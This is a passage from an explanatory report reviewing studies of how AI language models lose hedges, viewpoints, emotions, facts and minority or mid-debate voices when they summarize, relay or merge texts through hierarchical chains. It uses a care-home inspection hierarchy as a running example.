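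Arguments for and against survived almost equally, at 19 and 20 per cent, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain filters by quality, not ideology. But their texts gave each side one strong and one weak argument. If a briefing had two strong arguments for a policy and two weak ones against it, the same survival rates for strong and weak arguments would give the supporting side 64 per cent of the remaining phrases. A model with no political preference can therefore favour whichever side has the more familiar case. That could be a problem for civil servants, whose job includes raising points that most people wouldn't think of.

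Balanced texts also lost viewpoints. A text on data privacy began with three viewpoints, and an average of 0.91 remained after 100 steps. The original said that every approach involves trade-offs, but only 59 per cent of the final versions did. Descriptions of what different people believe often became lists of "pillars" or principles. The researchers counted a viewpoint as present only if the text contained at least two of its keywords, so they may have missed some that the model had reworded.

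An LLM judge, a language model that scores texts in place of human raters, gave the privacy texts low scores for advocacy. Their average rose from 1.04 to 1.88 on a scale from 1 (balanced) to 5 (prescriptive). But the final standard deviation was 1.46, which is possible with that average only if some texts scored above 4. A minority of chains must have become openly prescriptive while most stayed balanced. Ghafouri and Ferrara don't report which policies the prescriptive texts recommended, so those texts may have slanted strongly in opposite directions.

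Certainty came closer to settling at a single level. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very cautious to absurdly confident, started with certainty scores between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale and all ended near 4.4. The researchers scored the texts only at every tenth step, so there are no scores for a chain as short as a ministry's.

### Emotions and the final rewrite

Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed social media posts about leaving a job and moving to another city. In one set, the posts differed in emotional intensity. The two most intense lost more than three points on a 7-point scale, while a moderately emotional one lost less than one. In another set, each post expressed a different emotion. At the end of every chain, a model had to rewrite the text for a human reader. The table shows how often the LLM judge still recognized the original emotion:

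| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Disgust mostly turned into hope or anxiety, and hope into joy. Anxiety remained almost intact through 100 relays between models, but a single rewrite for a human then removed it from most texts, usually replacing it with hope. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model writes more positively for people because it is trying to be helpful, though they didn't test this explanation.

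If the effect carries over to official reports, the minister's note could be more reassuring than every report below it, even if the earlier summaries had preserved the inspectors' concern. The assumption of a constant bias per layer would also fail, because the bias would depend on who the next reader is. However, the posts were personal messages, and a model may be more likely to encourage an anxious person than to soften an inspection report. Rewriting for a human made little difference in the library, certainty and viewpoint experiments.

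These results only partly agree with those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield. ChatGPT in 2023 favoured negative details, while Gemini toned down negative emotions, especially in the last step. The two experiments measured different things, and a summary can keep bad news while describing it calmly. Still, an office shouldn't assume that a model's successor will slant text in the same direction.

### How readers judged the relayed texts

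Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of the five topics. Some read original texts, and others read versions that had been through 100 steps and the final rewrite.

People who read the original library article answered 81 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent among those who read the relayed version. Readers of the relayed version did well on the cost of the renovation and the share of residents in favour (78 and 88 per cent correct), but only 1 per cent could identify the councilman who had voted against it. They noticed that the text was less informative. Support for the renovation didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

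Readers rated the text about the university speaker much less fair after the relay, with ratings falling from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. They also gave more weight to safety and were less confident in their own position. But support for inviting the speaker stayed about the same, perhaps because many people already had a view on the question.

Readers trusted the relayed versions of the sweetener texts more than the originals. Credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the confident one. The originals were easy to improve on because the researchers had written them to sound too hesitant or too sure. A well-edited official report would be harder to improve on, and none of these readers saw a text after only three or four layers.

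### Errors in translation chains

Ghafouri and Ferrara mostly counted what disappeared. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the remaining statements were still true to the source. In this study, small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. A larger model split each version into separate statements and checked them against the original.

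On news articles, Llama 3.1 lost accuracy more than four times as fast when the intermediate language was Thai as when it was French. In chains that mixed several languages and models, accuracy had fallen to between 5 and 8 per cent by the tenth round. Each round involved three to five translations, so ten rounds took 30 to 50 model calls, many more than a ministry would use.

One article reported that a lorry driver had paid a fine after stone slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the article had a bus receiving the fine, and after 100 it had a small car receiving compensation. Each version was plausible, so the next model had no obvious sign of an error. The researchers didn't test whether such errors tended to favour one party, so their scores show distortion but not slant.

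Mohamed and colleagues slowed the damage by lowering the temperature and by giving the models stricter instructions to preserve every detail. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chains dropped slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Accuracy doesn't always level off, though. When the models rephrased English texts without translating them, it was still declining after 100 rounds. Current models are much larger than these and probably make fewer outright errors.

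### When the instruction is to keep everything

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that losses are avoidable. Zeng wrote short work briefs with 12 facts each, such as who owns a task, when it is due and what is forbidden. Each model in a six-step chain had to pass on the complete brief. Zeng tested five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and number, and three kinds of structured list.

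DeepSeek-v4-flash, the stronger of the two models tested, kept at least 97 per cent of the facts after six steps in every format. When told to keep every fact, it lost none. Most of the losses came in the first step, when the model put the brief into the required format. In a further test, the model also analysed the brief at each step before passing it on. This made the messages longer but changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points.

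A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept only 61 to 82 per cent of the facts after six steps, and the format affected how many it lost. When it wrote prose and was told to keep everything, it kept 96 per cent after one step and 82 after six. With a form that had six fixed headings, it kept only 80 per cent after one step but still had 75 after six. Zeng suggests that a strong model could fill in the form once and weaker ones could then pass it on, though this is untested. The form would work much like the fixed figures that Downs recommended.

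Repetition alone therefore doesn't ruin a text. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost half the hedges in one step when told to choose the important parts, while DeepSeek lost almost nothing in six steps when told to keep everything. The instructions probably explain much of this difference, but the models also differed, and Zeng's briefs contained names, numbers and rules rather than the opinions and doubts that Gemini dropped first. Zeng also notes that other studies found severe losses in chains whose stages had to transform the content. In one, accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages.

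Zeng also introduced an error after the third step, replacing the name of a task's owner with a wrong one. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in matching chains without the error (86 to 100 per cent). The error didn't noticeably damage the other 11 facts.

Zeng's test doesn't show whether stronger models correct the errors they receive. It used only the small model, and nothing in the message revealed that the name was wrong, so no model could have corrected it. A stronger model might notice a mistake that contradicts another part of the brief, such as a total that doesn't match its components.

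Slant is harder to notice than either kind of error, because an accurate but one-sided summary contains no contradiction. A model that relays everything faithfully adds almost no slant of its own, but it passes on nearly all the slant it receives (a carry-over close to 1). If the field report on Ashgrove House leaves out the fire door, the version that reaches the minister will leave it out too, even if every model in the chain relays the report perfectly.

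### How these chains differ from a ministry's

Most of these models could stop shortening once the text was short enough. After the library article had shrunk to about 50 words, Gemini could pass it on nearly unchanged, which may be why the losses levelled off. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter text every time but set no word limit, so removing a few words was enough. The inspectorate's chain, however, has to reduce 40 words on a care home to one line, then to part of a paragraph about a region. Each reduction requires a new choice about what to keep, so the selection could continue through all four layers.

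*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) measured how much information single summaries lose by having models summarize the same passages at increasing lengths and checking how many questions could still be answered from each summary. Larger models generally lost less at a given length, although a longer summary didn't always raise the number of answerable questions. Each summary was made directly from the original passage, so the results don't cover summaries of summaries.

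The chains in this section also carried one text at a time and mostly used the same model and instruction throughout. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked viewpoints and arguments at every step but report figures only for the end of the chain. For the early steps, they report only that viewpoints declined steeply and a clear gap opened between strong and weak arguments within the first 20 steps. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a paper on financial analysis, points out that researchers usually test compressed texts for quality or for how well a model performs a task with them, not for whether they still support the decision the source implied. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested here and may copy facts more reliably, but that wouldn't necessarily change which facts they prioritize.

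No published experiment appears to have passed AI summaries up a real or simulated hierarchy and compared each level with the original reports. The experiment with planted project decisions, described earlier, included summaries of summaries, but only of a single conversation. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) is closer in structure. It compared flat teams of AI agents with teams in which a manager agent could send work back for revision. The hierarchical teams used 51.5 per cent more tokens per report without improving its quality. Their reports also scored about 0.14 points lower on clarity for each time the manager sent work back, though the manager may have returned weaker drafts more often. However, the agents were revising a shared report, not condensing one another's summaries for a superior who would never see the source.

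## Loss of hedges and shifts of position under AI rewriting

The Ashgrove report contains one hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain. The manager said a faulty panel "may have been the cause" of the unanswered call bells. If a summary states that a faulty panel was the cause, it turns the manager's suggestion into a finding and makes the home look better. If the manager had said that poor training may have been the cause, losing the hedge would have made the home look worse. Losing a hedge strengthens the hedged claim, so it can make a summary more alarming or more reassuring depending on what the claim says.

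In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change a sentence's certainty when asked only to reword it. They recorded the direction of each change and then repeated the rewriting, so their results are relevant to both the per-layer bias and the drift.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Older tools score the certainty of each text separately and miss small increases. One classifier gave a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something a score of 0.997 out of 1, and 0.999 after an edit to "strongly support".

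Belem and colleagues instead had an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. The prompt didn't reveal which text was the original. The judge rated which text presented its main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers favoured different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie, and if they differed only in strength, the weaker answer counted.

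Let $J_i$ be the result for pair $i$, from −2 (the original is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is). The distortion rate is the share of $n$ pairs with any difference:

$$\mathrm{CD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}(J_i\neq 0)=\mathrm{CD}^{\uparrow}+\mathrm{CD}^{\downarrow}.$$

The arrows stand for increases and decreases. The net change, increases minus decreases, is the equivalent of *b* for certainty.

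To validate the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs of scientific sentences. They correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, using Kendall's rank correlation (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones). The average person scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47, so the judge's ratings matched the consensus better than a typical reader's. But the readers agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's verdict on a single sentence is therefore weak evidence, while rates over hundreds of sentences are more reliable, provided its errors don't favour one direction.

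An earlier version of the judge rated 100 pairs that the researchers had designed to be equally certain. It rated nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain, so distortion rates close to 13 per cent could be mostly noise.

### Certainty after one rewrite

Five models each paraphrased 397 one-sentence findings from research papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also rewrote the research findings for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in simpler language. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they sounded uncertain, so the X-ray sample contains more hedges than ordinary reports do. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose certainty changed, followed by the ratio of increases to decreases.

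| Model | Research, paraphrased | Research, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, research | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
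| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Even a plain paraphrase changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the research findings. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 did the opposite on X-ray sentences. Many of the changes were slight. If only changes with a "clearly" verdict are counted, the rate for news rewriting falls to 4 to 16 per cent, and increases still outnumber decreases in four of the five models.

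News writing tends to sound confident whether a person or a model writes it. When the same judge compared the research findings with real news sentences about them, it found a difference in 23.9 per cent of pairs, about half the lowest rate for any model. This isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because the journalists had different information and aims.

Shorter rewrites gained certainty more often, as would happen if models saved words by deleting hedges such as "may". But length seems to explain only part of the increase, because among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in roughly half of cases, often by choosing a stronger verb. For example, where one paper said that its studies "provide evidence" for a treatment, Claude Haiku wrote that scientists "have discovered" its effect.

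The direction of the change also depended on how certain the original finding was. Four of the five models raised certainty in 50 to 75 per cent of cases among the most cautious quarter of the research findings, and lowered it in 20 to 50 per cent among the most certain quarter. Some of this is unavoidable, because a sentence that is already certain has little room to become more so. But the two groups were the same size, so the limits of the scale alone don't explain why increases were more common.

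Belem and colleagues also set the temperature to zero to remove randomness. Distortion rose in every model, and most of the additional changes were increases. Peters and Chin-Yee had found fewer overgeneralized conclusions at a temperature of zero, so a setting that helps preserve the scope of a claim may not preserve its hedges.

### Five rewrites in a row

In the chain experiment, each model paraphrased its own previous output until it had produced five versions, and the judge compared every version with the original sentence.

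For the research findings, increases and decreases in certainty both jumped at the first rewrite and then nearly levelled off. Either the model rewrites everything in its own style each time, or it leaves text alone once the text is in that style. The whole distribution of the judge's scores still moved somewhat towards "more certain" between the first and fifth versions.

The results for the X-ray sentences were different. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. Across the models, the share of sentences with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rewrites. The share with lowered certainty stayed flat, below 15 per cent for every model except Llama 3.3. Claude Haiku's net change, raised minus lowered, therefore grew from about 11 sentences in every 100 to at least 25. The shift towards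 certainty compounded over five rewrites, and a ministry could plausibly have that many layers.

One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). A later version said effusions "may be present", and an even later one said they "are present". An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might accept every change.

The growth was slower than it would have been if each rewrite had acted afresh. If every rewrite had raised 20 per cent of the sentences not yet raised, and none had fallen back, the total after five would have been

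$$1-0.8^5\approx 67\%.$$

The actual figure of 40 per cent means that the first rewrite added as many sentences to the count of those that became more certain as the next four combined. But this count doesn't measure how far certainty rose. A sentence that goes from "could" to "may" counts the same as one that goes from "could" to "are", so sentences counted early may have become even more certain in later rewrites without changing the total.

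The two materials may have differed because the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the research findings. The prompts may also have contributed. Models paraphrasing research findings had to avoid copying phrases from the text, so they had to replace hedges immediately. The X-ray prompt had no such rule, so a hedge could survive one rewrite and weaken in the next. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

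People validated the judge only on scientific sentences, so its verdicts on X-ray sentences have less support. An older classifier did find a shift in the same direction after a single paraphrase by Claude Haiku, with 12.8 per cent of X-ray sentences raised and 0.2 per cent lowered. Nobody checked this by hand on the five-step chains.

### Larger models, whole documents and stricter prompts

Larger models reduced the distortion in some cases but didn't remove it. In news rewriting, the distortion rate was 74.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1 per cent, no better than that of its smallest version. On X-ray paraphrases, Opus 4.7 changed 27.4 per cent of sentences, almost as many as Haiku.

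The same model can also make one kind of text more cautious and another more certain. When GPT-5.4 rewrote research findings as news, it raised the certainty of 15.1 per cent of them and lowered that of 31.0 per cent, a net change of −15.9 points. On X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2 per cent and lowered it in 2.8 per cent, a net change of +13.4 points. A department that tested it only on science news would wrongly expect it to make medical reports more cautious too. Belem and colleagues tested these larger models on only one rewrite, so it isn't known whether the changes accumulate over repeated rewrites.

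An official is more likely to give a model a whole report than a single sentence. To test longer texts, the researchers used 500 research abstracts and the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. Models paraphrased the abstracts or reduced each to one sentence, and paraphrased or simplified the X-ray findings. The judge matched the claims in each original and its rewrite, then compared their certainty.

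In the abstracts, 15 to 25 per cent of matched claims changed in certainty, and increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1. In the X-ray findings, the rate was only 2 to 5 per cent, probably because most sentences in a full report are plain observations with nothing to strengthen. The few hedged sentences may still be the ones a doctor most needs to read correctly. These figures are preliminary, since no human ratings support the document judge. They also cover only claims that appear in both versions, so they exclude doubtful findings that a model drops altogether, which belong to selection.

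Prompt instructions did more to correct the bias towards greater certainty than to reduce the overall amount of distortion. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to the prompts for research findings: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate (add unsupported content), and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three in place, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news. The first two instructions did not reduce the excess of increases in certainty over decreases, but the third brought the two roughly into balance.

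In the earlier notation, that prompt moves *b* towards zero but leaves most of the random variation. If official prose behaves like the research findings, each sentence in a single note to a minister would still have about a 40 per cent chance of having changed in certainty. The researchers didn't try the instructions on X-ray sentences or in a chain, so they didn't test them where certainty kept rising.

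The models' own ratings of the claims hardly predicted whether they strengthened or weakened them (a correlation of about −0.1). This is evidence against the explanation that models strengthen claims they "believe" and weaken the others. The distortion could still come from habits learned from confident journalism or from training on human preferences.

### Writing from a position and reading it back

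Certainty about a fact is different from strength of opinion. An official may mildly support a policy, and a summary may report the support without saying that it is mild. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models preserve such a position when one call writes a text and another reads it.

The experiment used 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five positions from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". A model received a proposition and one of the positions and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. In a second call, the same model received only the proposition and the argument, and chose which of the five positions the argument expressed. Repeating this 100 times for each combination of proposition and position gave a five-by-five transition matrix for each proposition. The diagonal entries are the probabilities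 that each position came back unchanged, and their average is the preservation rate.

None of the nine models preserved more than 70 per cent of positions with the standard prompts. Guessing would preserve 20 per cent. The table shows the percentages preserved by three of the models, and by GPT-5.4 with the remedy that worked best.

| Model | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Average |
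|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 59.9 | 80.0 | 16.8 | 90.3 | 68.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.7 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6 | 14.7 | 70.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with review and more reasoning | 96.1 | 72.2 | 60.7 | 66.6 | 91.8 | 77.5 |

GPT-5.4 preserved almost all strong positions but almost no moderate ones. The main reason was what Liu and colleagues call polarization, in which a moderate position becomes the extreme one on the same side. This happened to 77.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's "Agree" arguments and 86.3 per cent of its "Disagree" arguments, and it accounted for about four-fifths of the model's total drift. The opposite change, from strong to moderate, was rarer in all nine models. A reader that was simply bad at judging intensity would probably make both mistakes about equally often.

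Departure from neutrality occurs when rewriting turns a neutral argument into support or opposition, as happened to 29.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's neutral arguments. Flipping occurs when rewriting turns support into opposition, or the reverse. GPT-5.4 flipped 7.6 per cent of its "Agree" arguments, and the older GPT-4o mini flipped 26.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues noticed flips when propositions contained negations or words such as "ban", and when a supporting argument conceded points to the other side. A civil servant's carefully qualified recommendation would often make such concessions.

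Nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned" to test whether the writing or the reading caused the drift. Most readers found disagreement in each of the 20 arguments meant to agree with the proposition. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." GPT-5.4 had argued for the wrong position, so the drift came from the writing. In the 20 arguments meant to disagree moderately, the readers saw moderate disagreement but GPT-5.4 saw strong disagreement, so the drift came from the model's reading. The test covered only one proposition, an unusual one to give an AI model, so it doesn't show which stage matters more in general.

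Most remedies had little effect. Worked examples and shuffled answer options barely changed GPT-4o mini's results. For GPT-5.4, the researchers instructed the model in each call to check its answer as an impartial reviewer would, which raised preservation from 59.3 to 63.7 per cent. Having the model reason for longer as well raised it to 77.5 per cent. That combination prevented the loss of most moderate positions but preserved neutral ones less often than the standard prompts did, so an office whose briefings are mainly neutral could preserve fewer positions by adopting it.

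These results don't measure summarizing, because the writing model was given only a label and no document to condense. It also had no instructions on how forceful an argument for "Agree" should be compared with one for "Agree strongly". A model summarizing an official's mild recommendation, however, can copy the official's own words.

Liu and colleagues leave longer chains to future work, and multiplying the matrix by itself, as in the invented example earlier, gives only an extrapolation. For GPT-5.4, the average matrix would leave hardly any moderate positions after four rounds and about a quarter of the neutral ones, with nearly everything else at one extreme or the other. Real summaries could differ because each round in the calculation starts from a bare label, whereas a real layer receives a text that may contain qualifications the label leaves out. The matrices also vary by proposition,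 and multiplying their average doesn't give the average of the separate products.

### Does certainty rise or converge?

Certainty rose in the X-ray chains, and it also rose in some of Ghafouri and Ferrara's ten texts about sweeteners, although all ten ended near 4.4 out of 10. The four most cautious texts, which started between 2.4 and 4.1, gained 0.5 to 1.8 points, while the five most assertive, which started between 5.8 and 7.2, lost 1.3 to 2.6.

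A pull towards one level can therefore look like a general rise in certainty if most of the starting texts are cautious. If each layer closes a fifth of the gap, as in the earlier example, a text that starts at 2.4 reaches about 3.6 after four layers, and one that starts at 7.2 falls to about 5.5. A judge that only picks the more certain version would record an increase for the first and a decrease for the second, so the more common result would depend on the mix of texts.

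The research findings fit this account fairly well, since cautious sentences tended to gain certainty and confident ones often lost some. The X-ray sentences fit less well. Half of them were confident, yet the share that lost certainty stayed flat over five rewrites. This may be because models tone down exaggeration rather than confidence itself. The most assertive sweetener texts presented their claims as "biological certainty" or "mathematical fact", while "The right lung is clear" is confident without exaggerating.

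Several other differences could have contributed. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked their model for the important parts of a text, so it could drop a doubtful claim, while Belem and colleagues required a one-sentence paraphrase that kept the claim. The models also differed, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The sweetener chains used Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a related model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, raised certainty more often than it lowered it on both kinds of sentence.

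Chain length is harder to rule out. The X-ray chains stopped after five rewrites, and the first new score in the sweetener chains came after ten. Certainty could rise for several steps and then fall without either experiment detecting the reversal. The measures also differ, since one scores each text and the other compares two texts. Scoring each text might miss a small final change from "may be present" to "are present".

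Strong positions stayed strong in *Stance Drift*, whereas the strongest sweetener texts lost the most certainty. The *Stance Drift* results don't settle whether rewriting weakens strong positions, because the debate arguments started from a label and went through only one round.

The two findings are compatible. The best-supported explanation for their difference is that the experiments started with different texts, because both found that cautious texts tend to gain certainty. The data don't rule out a separate, steady loss of hedges. Both explanations predict that a cautious official report would become more certain over the first few layers. A pull towards moderate confidence would leave some doubt in the minister's note, while a steady loss of hedges would eventually remove it all.

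## Merging many reports at each level

The chains described so far carried one text at a time. A ministry works more like a tree, in which each level receives several reports, merges them and passes on a single text. The automated version, hierarchical summarization, began as a way to summarize documents too long for a model to read at once. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, describe the usual procedure:

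1. Software splits the document into chunks of a fixed length (8,000 tokens in their experiments).
2. A model summarizes each chunk separately.
3. The software joins neighbouring summaries up to a length limit, and the model summarizes the joined text.
4. The last step repeats with the new summaries until only one remains.

In the inspectorate, inspection reports take the place of the chunks, and the organisation chart determines which reports are merged. Every merge leaves less room for each home. A 100-word regional paragraph covering 60 homes has fewer than two words per home, so the writer has to describe the homes as a group.

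How homes are grouped can change the message. Suppose five teams cover 12 homes each, and each team has five homes in poor condition. Each team can fairly write that most of its homes are in order, and the directorate can fairly write that all five teams say so. A reader of the directorate's briefing could not tell that 25 of the 60 homes are in poor condition. If two teams covered 24 of those 25 homes, the directorate would instead learn that every home in two areas was in poor condition.

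Rare faults can disappear in the same way. If one of each team's 12 homes has a fire door that doesn't close, each team may leave it out as a single fault. If they all do, nobody higher up learns that there are five such doors, perhaps all from the same contractor.

### Competition for space

Arguments that share a text already compete for space when models relay it, and merging adds more competitors. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* measures what fits at each length. The researchers had GPT-5.2 break passages of about 5,000 tokens into claims, arrange them from main points down to details, and write multiple-choice questions about them. If GPT-4.1 mini can answer $k$ of the $N$ questions at one level of detail from a summary, the distortion is

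$$D = 1-\frac{k}{N}.$$

In summaries under about 300 words, small models such as GPT-5 nano preserved about as much as larger ones. Above 500 words, the small models made poor use of the extra space. A line or paragraph in a briefing is well below 300 words, so a department may not gain much coverage there by buying a larger model. But the test used single passages, and merging several reports could be harder for small models.

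The study also calculates the shortest possible summary that answers $k$ questions. It counts the words needed to state each claim and includes the shortest claims first, with every question at a level counting equally. In the Ashgrove report, "the kitchen passed its hygiene check" takes six words, while "two residents said night staff had not answered call bells" takes ten, so the shortest summary would include the kitchen claim first. Choosing claims this way can slant a summary toward good news if good news takes fewer words than complaints, which often need a speaker and a qualification.

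### Minority views

Officials running public consultations face a similar problem when they condense thousands of comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten policy and social questions and tested 18 models as summarizers. It also trained a small model to predict people's ratings of how well a summary represents a given opinion. That model's predictions correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

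The researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented these self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and the average gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the results.

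Some gap is reasonable, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions can't give a rare view as much space as a common one. But the two methods mostly identified different people, with an overlap below 10 per cent. Those who described themselves as a minority often expressed uncertainty, for example about whether tariffs would help. A summary that drops hedged statements could therefore underrepresent these people even if their views are common.

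The models summarized all the opinions in one step. Scores stopped improving once the input exceeded about 100 opinions. That might be a reason to work in batches, but the researchers didn't test whether merging the batch summaries would lose more minority views.

### Contradictions

Suppose an inspector finds staffing at Ashgrove House adequate, while residents' families tell another office that nobody comes at night. A merged summary that calls staffing "broadly adequate" hides the disagreement, so readers at the next level have no reason to investigate.

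Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, studied this with film reviews. In about 40 per cent of the films, critics openly disagreed on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. The researchers compared two ways of merging the reviews. In one, a model read all the reviews and combined them itself. In the other, a model first recorded each critic's opinion of each aspect, software calculated the overall verdict that disagreed least with the critics, and a model put that verdict into words. An LLM judge scored how well each summary preserved disagreements, from 1 to 10:

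| Model writing the summary | Model combines the reviews | Software combines the opinions first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

The calculation greatly improved the small Llama models' summaries but made GPT-5's worse, perhaps because GPT-5 no longer received the reviews themselves. A department with a strong model may get better summaries by giving it the conflicting reports instead of a precomputed verdict.

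*A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard. Each intermediate summary has a yes-or-no label for whether its sources disagree, and the final prompt includes an instruction to mention the conflict wherever the label is "yes". This keeps a dispute visible, but if the intermediate summary has dropped one side, the final model can't explain what the dispute is about.

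### Which speakers a debate summary leaves out

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* tests whether a merged text treats its contributors equally. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches.

Ordinary similarity scores are poorly suited to this task. In an invented debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. Another model, Qwen3, reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. This method correctly ranked the paraphrase above the swapped summary, but only narrowly, at 0.56 to 0.50. Three experts checked 30 of Qwen3's reconstructions and judged 96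 per cent accurate.

When the models summarized a whole debate at once, most neglected speakers in the middle. For Claude Sonnet 4, the fitted curve implies a score of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.16 for a speaker two-thirds of the way through, and 0.22 for the last. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, ignored many middle speakers completely. GPT-5 showed the least bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't significantly reduce the effect of speaking order.

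The researchers then tried two hierarchical methods. In the one-level method, a model summarized each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal) and then merged the summaries. In the two-level method, it merged the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately, and then combined the four results.

The one-level method made GPT-5's coverage nearly even but hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's, and it strengthened the small models' bias toward late speakers. The two-level method reduced the bias in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4, it narrowed the range of coverage to about 0.25 to 0.38, with the first speaker losing some coverage and the middle speakers gaining some. The one-level method resembles a ministry that summarizes each report and then merges the summaries. Merging by theme, as the two-level method does, would also help an inspectorate notice five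 faulty fire doors spread across five teams.

Speakers of languages other than English were still less accurately represented, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of that loss may come from the translations, or from the software that compared texts across languages. The Claude summaries also included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. With Phi-4, this party gap became measurable only after the hierarchical methods had improved coverage of people who spoke in the middle of the speaking order. The analysis accounted for speaking order but not for differences in the content of the speeches, so it doesn't prove that party caused the gap.

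### Averaging leaves a shared bias in place

It may seem that merging many reports should cancel out their slants. It does cancel random differences, but not a push that all the reports share. Suppose each field report has slant

$$x_i = b + e_i,$$

where $b$ = 0.05 is the shared bias towards reassuring, on the scale from −1 to +1, and $e_i$ is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of $n$ reports is

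$$\bar{x} = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i,$$

and the standard deviation of its noise is $0.3/\sqrt{n}$. The last column below assumes bell-shaped noise.

| Reports merged | Shared bias | Remaining noise | Chance that the average is slanted towards reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.009 | Nearly 100% |

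Merging 100 reports cuts the noise to a tenth but leaves the bias at 0.05. The direction of the slant, which was nearly random in a single report, becomes almost certain. Regional summaries will also agree more closely, and a director could mistake this agreement for evidence that they are right.

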